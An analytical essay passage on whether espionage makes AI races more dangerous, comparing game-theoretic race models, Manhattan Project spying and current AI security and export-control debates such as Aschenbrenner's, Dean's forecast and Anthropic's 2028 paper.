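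Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that honest disclosure could have prevented the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961, when the Americans learned their mistake, they had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviets had 4. It is doubtful that disclosure would have prevented the race, because the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after learning that it was ahead.

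Espionage is also more lopsided in reality than in any of these models. In 1945 Moscow knew a great deal about Los Alamos, while Washington knew little about the Soviet project and didn't realise how much Moscow knew. A leader that doesn't know spies have narrowed its lead has no reason to cut corners in response, at least until it finds out. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the case in which everyone knows everything could represent a world where spies make secrets impossible, but they also list spying among the things that future models should include.

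### When catching up makes a race safer

In the original model, a smaller lead never makes the race safer. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a different result in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology. The technology is completely safe at the highest of three levels of knowledge. Until then, each state can wait, use the most powerful version it can build, or, once it has reached the second level, use a weaker version that it understands better. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 if there is a disaster.

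A state that is behind may gamble on technology it barely understands, because it expects to lose otherwise. In one example, each gamble has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the state catches up to the second level, it can get the same performance with a 1 per cent risk. It may then prefer the safer version, in which case catching up makes the race safer.

This happens only if enmity is high and the lagging state's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. Otherwise the lagging state prefers to wait. Catching up makes the race more dangerous because it gives that state technology worth using.

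The two models differ mainly in what a follower gains by catching up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it gains only a better chance of winning, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it also learns to use the same technology more safely. Stolen research on how to control an AI system might bring that second benefit, but stolen model weights come without the knowledge that went into making them. Stafford and colleagues assume a state can't use anything beyond its own level of knowledge, so their reassuring result doesn't cover the theft of weights.

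Even stolen safety research could make a disaster more likely. In another example, with low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version of its AI if the chance of disaster is above about 20 per cent, but both always use it if the chance is below about 17 per cent. A safety improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore increase the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would start using that version.

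A thief that runs a stolen AI model can also cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their mathematical model to races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. They find that both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions.

Stafford and colleagues briefly consider what would happen if cyber espionage made secrets impossible to keep. Two bitter rivals might behave more cautiously once they were level. But countries previously too far behind to take part could join the race, and a country with a temporary lead would have a reason to use it before others stole its secrets. Stafford and colleagues don't model this fully, and it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

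### Enmity and the spy scandal of 1946

In all three models, higher enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two countries are already hostile or because losing the race would be very damaging. Exposing spies mostly affects the first of these, hostility.

The effect depends on how hostile the countries were initially. In the original model with a lead of 0.4, raising enmity from 0.8 to 1 increases the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, while halving the lead increases it by 25, so between bitter rivals the loss of the lead probably matters more than the added enmity. But if enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster goes from 20 to 60 per cent, so a spy scandal between countries on tolerable terms could do more damage than the theft.

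The 1946 negotiations over international control of atomic energy are a useful historical check on these models. That February, the press reported that Soviet spies had been seeking atomic secrets in Canada and the United States. The affair exposed Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had passed on reactor data and a uranium sample. American officials were then drafting a plan for international control, which they presented to the United Nations in June. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study these negotiations in *International Control of Powerful Technology*.

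They report that the scandal greatly reduced support for international control among the public and the political elite. Even some scientists became less willing to speak up for it, as rumours spread that Congress would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. President Truman stopped supporting civilian control of atomic energy at home. General Groves, who wanted the military in charge, may have leaked the story, though the source could also have been in the FBI or the Justice Department. If Groves was the source, an American official's use of the spying caused part of the damage.

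The talks had failed by the end of 1946, and they would very probably have failed even without the scandal. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. Stalin had been fully committed to his own bomb since August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union were also quarrelling over Eastern Europe, Iran and Turkey. In the same month as the scandal, the American diplomat George Kennan sent Washington an influential telegram arguing that Soviet policy was inherently expansionist.

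Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy towards the Soviet Union. The episode is decent evidence that exposed espionage can increase enmity, but it does little to show that espionage can wreck an agreement that would otherwise have succeeded.

### Sabotage, war and bargaining

The most serious objection to these models is that they give the players so few choices. A losing team can only take less care or accept defeat, whereas a real government could also sabotage its rival's data centres, cut off its supplies or go to war. While only the United States had atomic bombs, the generals Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting them, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war.

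Stopping every spy could be dangerous if war is possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes a dilemma for an American government project to build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Rivals may keep pace with the project if they can spy on it, but they may attack it if they can't. A successful theft might therefore prevent a war by convincing a rival that it isn't hopelessly behind, though it would also make the race closer.

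*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models how rivals can also bargain: the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal needs no outside enforcer if both sides do better by keeping it. Espionage could undermine such a deal, because a country that can steal the discoveries has less reason to give up anything for them.

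Bargaining and restraint also change the value of information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each speed up, slow down or pause their AI development at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is high enough, selfish companies can hold back without a government forcing them to, partly because each knows the other can respond if it races ahead.

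That restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress before releasing a model, because a longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival notices. A spy who shortened the delay would make restraint easier, the opposite of the "curse of too much information". The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues let the teams choose only once, so a team can use information to win but not to hold its rival to restraint. An AI race lasts for years, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic. They model companies, but think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

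The simpler models leave out war and bargaining, but their explanation of why a narrow lead discourages caution is still plausible. However, they can't settle whether preventing espionage would make the world safer overall, because that depends on choices they don't include.

### How to disclose capabilities without methods

A large lead brings its full safety benefit only if the leader knows about it. In the original model, suppose again that enmity is 0.8, and that the leader has a capability of 1 while its rival has only 0.2. If the leader knows both capabilities, it chooses complete safety, and the chance of disaster is zero. If it has no spies or other source of information, it knows only its own capability. It then chooses a safety of 1 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.56, because the rival might be close, and the chance of disaster is about 44 per cent.

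One reply is that a country can keep its techniques secret while making its capabilities public. The Manhattan Project hid both, but AI companies routinely sell access to their models and publish test scores without revealing their training methods. Rivals can then judge the size of the lead without spying, so preventing theft would protect the lead without hiding how large it is.

Rivals would still need a reason to believe what they are told. A country might exaggerate its progress, as Khrushchev did, to persuade others to give up, or understate it to avoid provoking them. A demonstration is hard to fake, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953 were partly meant to deter rivals. But a demonstration shows only the least that a country can do. A developer that releases an AI model may have a better one in its laboratory.

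A rival would need some kind of inspection to rule out a stronger hidden model. Zaidi and Dafoe describe how this was difficult in 1946 because any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet weaknesses and shown them what to bomb. Inspectors looking for a hidden AI model might similarly learn the developer's training methods or find a way to steal the weights. Nobody has yet shown how to let a rival check what an AI laboratory can do without also helping the rival catch up.

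## How the historical cases are used to argue about AI

Writers on AI policy use the history of the atomic bomb to support very different proposals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from the nuclear field. Some writers want treaties and inspectors. Others cite espionage and crash programmes to argue that AI companies should guard their secrets better than Los Alamos did, or that the United States should start a new Manhattan Project.

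### Keeping secrets before a rival wants them

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for secrecy in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. His historical example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who urged American colleagues in 1939 and 1940 to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Most refused at first, because openness was a matter of principle in physics. In the autumn of 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how readily graphite absorbs neutrons and found that it might work as a moderator. Szilard persuaded him, after a quarrel, not to publish. A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe also measured graphite but wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable. The German project turned to heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

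Bothe might have found his mistake if he had been able to read Fermi's result, so withholding a single number can be valuable. But withholding this one probably did not decide much. Another German physicist soon traced the error to impurities, and the German army preferred heavy water partly because very pure graphite was expensive. Germany also decided against a project on the American scale. Szilard's effort to keep results out of journals did nothing to stop Soviet spies, and the sudden lack of publications even helped convince Georgii Flerov that the Americans were working on a bomb.

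Aschenbrenner wants AI companies to protect both their model weights and their algorithmic secrets. He thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would have done China little good. He worried most about the theft of a future model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could use it to develop its successor. The algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner, in his view, because companies were already developing the methods that such a model would use. Without better security, he predicted, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

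He estimated that stolen secrets could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about 3.2 times a year. At that rate a tenfold saving takes two years, so his estimate presumes an American lead at least that long. He also thought export controls had raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs perhaps threefold, and that American companies were giving away an advantage of about the same size through carelessness.

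His remedies include data centres cut off from the internet, research in secure rooms, strict vetting, and regular test attacks by the National Security Agency. He accepts that this might slow research by a tenth. A company that accepted the delay alone would lose ground to its American competitors, but he argues that the country would gain if every company did. He also points out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

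Aschenbrenner's deadline passed in June 2026. Chinese models have stayed months behind the leading American ones, as he expected if security failed, but leaked secrets are only one possible explanation. Chinese developers also had published research, rented chips and good engineers. They could also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. His measures would have done little to stop this, because even a company with perfect security can sell its model's answers.

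The Manhattan Project also leaked despite using many of Aschenbrenner's remedies. The Army ran it, fenced its sites and limited what most workers knew, but two physicists still gave the Soviet Union accounts of the implosion bomb. One reply is that the Army was mainly looking for German agents. Another is that dividing up knowledge did limit what most of the spies could pass on. Russell McNutt could supply only fragments of one plant's design, while Klaus Fuchs did the most damage because he could attend meetings across Los Alamos. That supports Aschenbrenner's advice to restrict the details of each breakthrough to a few dozen people. But the laboratory allowed those meetings because they helped its scientists solve problems, so the restriction might slow a company by more than a tenth.

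### A forecast based on the Manhattan Project's spies

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI greatly surpasses people by the end of 2027. One of its supplements, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), predicts how well the leading American and Chinese projects will protect their weights and secrets.

He starts with about 1,000 people at the leading American company who had access to important secrets in 2024. He assumes that about 0.5 per cent of them, or five people, were leaking to China, which he writes is about the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's 1,000 most important employees. He expects the rate to peak in 2026 at 1 per cent of about 2,000 people with access, or 20 leakers.

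The historical rate of spying depends heavily on whom one counts. Los Alamos had four known spies and a technical staff of about 3,000, a rate of 0.13 per cent. The 2021 study *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* counts the Manhattan Project's whole workforce and puts the share below 0.1 per cent. Both figures omit any undiscovered spies, and Oscar Seborer's role became public only in 2019.

The choice makes a large difference to Dean's conclusions. He predicts that by 2027 the company will have cut the number of people with access to about 200, and that at least one spy will probably still be among them. If each person is a spy with probability p, independently of the others, then

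chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰

This gives 63 per cent if p is 0.5 per cent, but only 23 per cent at the Los Alamos rate. Dean also relied on an anonymous poll of security professionals, who thought such a spy was plausible. He polled them at workshops on AI security, though, and people who attend those probably worry about theft more than most.

Spies in AI would also have different motives. The Soviet Union attracted idealists in many countries, and most of the atomic spies volunteered. The 2021 study suggests that nationalism, money and a belief in open-source software are more likely motives today. It adds that money may tempt more people in private companies than it did in the Manhattan Project, because the penalties are lower. Linwei Ding's sentence of less than a year is consistent with that claim about penalties.

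Dean's comparison of algorithmic secrets and model weights as targets is more convincing than his base rate. He estimates that a useful part of a month's algorithmic secrets could fit into one kilobyte, about a long paragraph, while the weights would fill two terabytes. He calls the secrets a million times smaller, but by his own figures they are two billion times smaller. An employee could memorise a paragraph and walk out with it, though it is unclear whether a rival could use it without the experience behind it.

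Several of his predictions now have something to be compared with.

| Dean's forecast | Public evidence in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China stays about six months behind until early 2027 | CAISI estimated eight months in the spring |
| Chinese companies begin merging into one national project around mid-2026 | No sign of it, and dozens of developers still compete |
| Some 2,000 people have access to the leading American company's secrets through 2026 | No public count |
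| China steals the weights of the best American model in early 2027 | Not yet due, and no confirmed theft |

Dean was close on the lag and apparently wrong about centralisation, unless China has merged its efforts in secret. In his forecast, centralisation gives China an early start on security and leads to a single vast development zone. Without it, China has no obvious project ready to exploit a stolen model. That doesn't make theft much less likely, since Soviet spies delivered thousands of pages before Stalin built a serious programme to use them. Dean also expects the American government to discover the theft within a month. The Americans took four years to identify Fuchs, but copying two terabytes out of a data centre leaves more traces than handing over papers.

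### Denying China chips and answers

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues from more recent history. It points out that the Chinese government launched major programmes to support its chip industry years before the United States restricted exports. Chinese developers still say they lack compute, so Anthropic concludes that money could not make up for the controls. In its view, Chinese models have stayed close through talent, chips smuggled in or used abroad, and distillation.

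It then describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has closed both loopholes and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has done nothing and the two countries are about even. Anthropic argues that a large lead would also make AI safer, because companies in a close race are tempted to skip precautions. The simplest models of such races support this argument if the leader knows how far ahead it is.

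Anthropic's argument is persuasive partly because of the scenarios it chose. Anthropic leaves out a scenario in which the controls tighten and China catches up anyway, and one in which they loosen and the Americans keep their lead. It also doesn't show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells models in competition with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

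General Groves thought he had denied the Soviet Union uranium, but Soviet prospectors found plenty once Stalin made it a priority. Anthropic doesn't discuss this cautionary case. It does consider whether controls might similarly spur Chinese chipmaking, and replies that there is little evidence of China challenging the American lead in chips. That is reasonable for the next few years, because learning to build lithography machines that took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop is harder than finding uranium.

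Anthropic also calls distillation "systematic industrial espionage". It says Chinese developers used thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. The phrase fits that alleged fraud better than it fits the collection of answers, because Anthropic sells such answers to its customers.

### Calls for a new Manhattan Project

In its 2024 annual report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AI that matches or beats people at every mental task. The measures it proposed were milder than the name suggests: long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest military priority for the supplies they need. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) traces how the comparison spread. In February 2025 the American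 energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The argument from the Manhattan Project is that a government built the bomb in three and a half years by concentrating money and talent, so it could do the same for AI. But a government programme would add less now, because American AI companies already spend enormous sums and employ many of the best researchers, whereas no company was making atomic bombs in 1942. It could still provide things that companies can't easily buy, such as faster permits for power stations and protection against foreign intelligence services. Aschenbrenner's case for government involvement rests mostly on security. A security specialist told him that China could probably steal model weights from even a determined private company if it made the theft its top priority.

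A central programme would also have to choose what to build. The Manhattan Project had a fixed goal and pursued two materials and two bomb designs in case one failed. The Soviet computer industry committed to a single approach, copying IBM, for two decades. An American AI programme that funded several companies would depend less on a single choice, but it would also be less like the Manhattan Project.

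The rival's reaction is a more serious concern. President Truman's announcement of an American hydrogen bomb pushed Stalin into ordering a Soviet one within weeks. An American government that declared a race to powerful AI might similarly push China into the national project that Dean expected it to have started by now.

### Whether stolen ideas matter if progress comes from scale

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* (2021) argues that the value of spying depends on what drives AI progress. The scaling hypothesis holds that existing methods will eventually produce transformative AI if developers make their models large enough. If that is right, there may be no algorithmic counterpart to the implosion design, and a rival gains little by stealing abstract ideas. If progress instead depends on a few key insights, a spy could pass them on in a sentence. The study adds that even under the scaling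 hypothesis, spies might help their employers a lot by reporting how a leading developer selects its data or assembles its computers.

Spies can't easily pass on what researchers call taste, the trained sense of which experiments are worth trying. The study describes taste as tacit knowledge that probably can't be stolen. Its conclusions are less certain about how much better the leaders' taste is than their closest competitors', which would determine how much the difficulty of stealing it protects their lead.

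Anthropic has explained AI progress in two different ways within a single year. In its May paper, it wrote that most gains in capability had historically come from using more compute. In December, its chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated in recent years (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The two statements cover different periods, so both could be true. A figure from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, supports the December statement. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to McCandlish in ifeng's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

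Others agree that algorithms matter a great deal. *My picture of the present in AI* offers a rough guess that they account for 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year.

The 2021 study's reason for playing down stolen ideas now looks weaker. But algorithmic progress could equally consist of hundreds of small improvements that only work together, rather than a few key insights. A spy who brought home ten of those improvements might help very little.

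If a follower is eight months behind and steals every improvement the leader made in that time, a rough calculation suggests that the theft would help as much as multiplying the follower's compute by about 2.2 at Aschenbrenner's rate, or about 3.3 at the rate of Ho and colleagues. That would greatly help a country with a fifth of the leader's compute, but it wouldn't close the gap. These figures are upper limits, because the follower will have worked out some of the improvements itself. They would be too low only if the leader had made a discovery far more important than its usual monthly progress, as Aschenbrenner expected.

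The follower also gains from waiting, even without spying. The December 2025 analysis *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability falls about sixtyfold a year. One reader objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The reader expected that excluding these models would give a figure similar to earlier estimates.

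Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and the May paper explains why. Researchers discover better algorithms by running experiments, and experiments need chips. A country short of chips can't run as many experiments, so it gains more from stealing the results of others. Export controls therefore make algorithmic secrets more valuable to China and more important for American companies to protect, a connection that Anthropic's policy proposals don't stress. Similarly, the stolen implosion design helped the Soviets use plutonium in a bomb, which weakened the Western attempt to control uranium ore.

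AI companies behave as though their secrets are valuable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, studied from inside Anthropic how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google as well as with China, so its explanation doesn't show which rival it had in mind.

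### How far an AI model resembles a bomb

Arguments from atomic history depend on particular similarities, and some of these are much closer than others.

| Feature | Atomic bomb in the 1940s | Leading AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief gets | A design, useless without fissile material | Weights that run on suitable computers, or methods that still need training |
| Scarce input | Fissile material, tied up in each weapon | Compute, which people can reuse and rent |
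| Pace of change | One design still worked years later | Better models every few months |
| Who leads | Governments | Companies that sell access |
| How rivals learn of success | Explosions and fallout | Products and test scores, while the best models may stay hidden |

The most important distinction is between stealing a design and stealing a finished product. After receiving Fuchs's papers, the Soviet Union needed four years and hundreds of thousands of workers to make a bomb. Someone who stole two terabytes of model weights could start using them almost at once. Twenty-five Nvidia H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold one copy, and a practical system would need a few more. Aschenbrenner compares the theft of weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

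Unlike a stolen bomb, which does the same damage whoever owns it, a stolen model would be more useful to a country with more compute, which could run more copies. A country with a fifth as much compute as another could run about a fifth as many. A few copies might be enough to hack a particular target. A shortage of compute would matter more in Aschenbrenner's worst case, in which China uses a stolen model to automate AI research, because the copies and their experiments would compete for the same chips.

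*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading company 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is just one of several inputs. A thief would face the same limit and have fewer chips. A much more capable model could ease that limit by choosing better experiments, so the worst case remains possible.

Compute, like fissile material, is scarce and hard to make. Unlike plutonium, chips can be rented by the hour, and the same chip can train a model or serve customers, including customers in other countries. In May Anthropic complained that American law restricted the sale of chips to China but not their use over the internet, and the US government moved to limit that use only in November. But chips become obsolete within a few years, so controls on them can keep working. Plutonium lasts for decades, so once the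 Soviet Union had made enough for a bomb, cutting off its ore could not take that bomb away.

Any single theft is worth less when the frontier is moving, because a model stolen today may be second-rate by next year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) studied figures that OpenAI had published on how well its models predict unfamiliar computer code before the last stages of training. The error measure fell by 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026. This measure leaves out the later training that teaches models to solve problems, so it doesn't prove that overall ability has sped up as much. But if it has, a thief would have to steal models more often to keep up. Similarly, the East German economy lost the benefit of stolen technology within a few years unless its spies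 kept delivering more.

Military AI may be an exception, because a stolen model could stay useful to a government for years if its enemies hadn't fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit. A model that could improve itself, as Aschenbrenner fears, would also be an exception.

Companies lead AI development, and they need to reach customers. Los Alamos never had to sell anything, so only an insider could learn much about its work. An AI company makes its best public model available to millions of people every day, and its staff can leave for a competitor. The atomic case is therefore a better guide to protecting a company's research than to protecting its products.

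### Critics of the nuclear analogy

Gibbons finds the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons useful in one respect, because both technologies give a few people enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model. But a launch kills people directly within half an hour, while a released model causes harm later, when people misuse it.

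She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Trouble With the Nuclear AI Analogy", which finds no nuclear counterpart to the public release of "a generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". This is also a strong objection to arguments about theft, because when a developer publishes a model's weights, every rival government gets what its spies would otherwise have to steal. The closest atomic parallel is the Smyth Report, which left out the bomb design.

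AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects more broadly that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a weapon, so policies designed for nuclear technology would fit it badly. Defenders of the nuclear comparison reply that the risks are what matter. Chakravorti (2026) argues in *Foreign Policy* that AI should be compared to nuclear weapons rather than the Industrial Revolution, because AI and nuclear weapons both brought dangers to the whole system and early years of brinkmanship that institutions couldn't handle. A research paper from OpenAI also suggests the early Cold War as perhaps the closest parallel, but its reason is that several powerful new technologies arrived together then and changed how governments thought about security.

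These critics and defenders are mostly arguing about how to govern AI. Their dispute matters less for espionage, where a limited comparison can be sound even if the technologies differ in almost every other way. An intelligence service needs access, recruits and people who understand the material, whether it is trying to steal a bomb design or an algorithm. The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is much more damaging to proposals for keeping it from a rival. Groves could buy up uranium because hardly anyone else wanted it, but export controls on chips also affect hospitals, universities and phone companies.

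The historian Adam Tooze objects to the comfort that people take from historical analogies for AI. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people facing uncertainty reach for a story whose ending is known and bearable, such as the nuclear arms race, which ended without a nuclear war and with the West winning. He applied this argument to the White House, which had linked its Genesis Mission for AI to the Manhattan Project, in a newspaper column that Caixin ran in Chinese as *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (2026). He thought the comparison gave a sanitised picture of the danger and hid what was new about AI, which private companies had developed from the business of search engines and advertising.

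Tooze is right about speeches that cite Los Alamos as a triumph. His criticism fits Aschenbrenner less well, since the story of the Soviet spies is alarming to an American reader. Yet even Aschenbrenner ends his account of fission research happily, with secrecy coming "just in time". A reader who remembers only the part about Germany might think secrecy had worked.

### Races against imagined rivals

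Szilard's life complicates the lesson Aschenbrenner takes from him. In 1939 Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, and he helped draft Albert Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt. Late in 1944 American investigators in newly liberated Strasbourg found papers showing that the German project was nowhere near a bomb. Szilard spent much of 1945 trying to prevent an arms race with the Soviet Union and the use of the bomb against Japanese cities.

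Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had a similar experience while working on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s. He and his colleagues believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, which turned out in 1961 to be false. Both men had good reasons for their fears, and both concluded that their own side had done much to create the danger.

The same mistake is possible with AI. Much of the case for an American crash programme depends on the idea that China is running one. Aschenbrenner himself wrote in 2024 that China's leaders probably didn't yet take the prospect of human-level AI fully seriously. By the end of 2026 there was no public sign of a Chinese national project to build the most powerful model. Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

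However, American officials have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet bomb surprised them in 1949 after they had assumed for years that it was far off, and a government that dismisses a rival because it sees no crash programme could repeat that mistake. Soviet leaders hid their crash programme, and a Chinese project to train AI models would be easier to hide than a plutonium plant.

Countries that wrongly believe they are in a race can also start a real one. The Americans and British began their bomb projects largely because they feared Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany never came close. Soviet spies reported on those projects, and according to Pavel Fitin, their first documents started organised Soviet work on the bomb.
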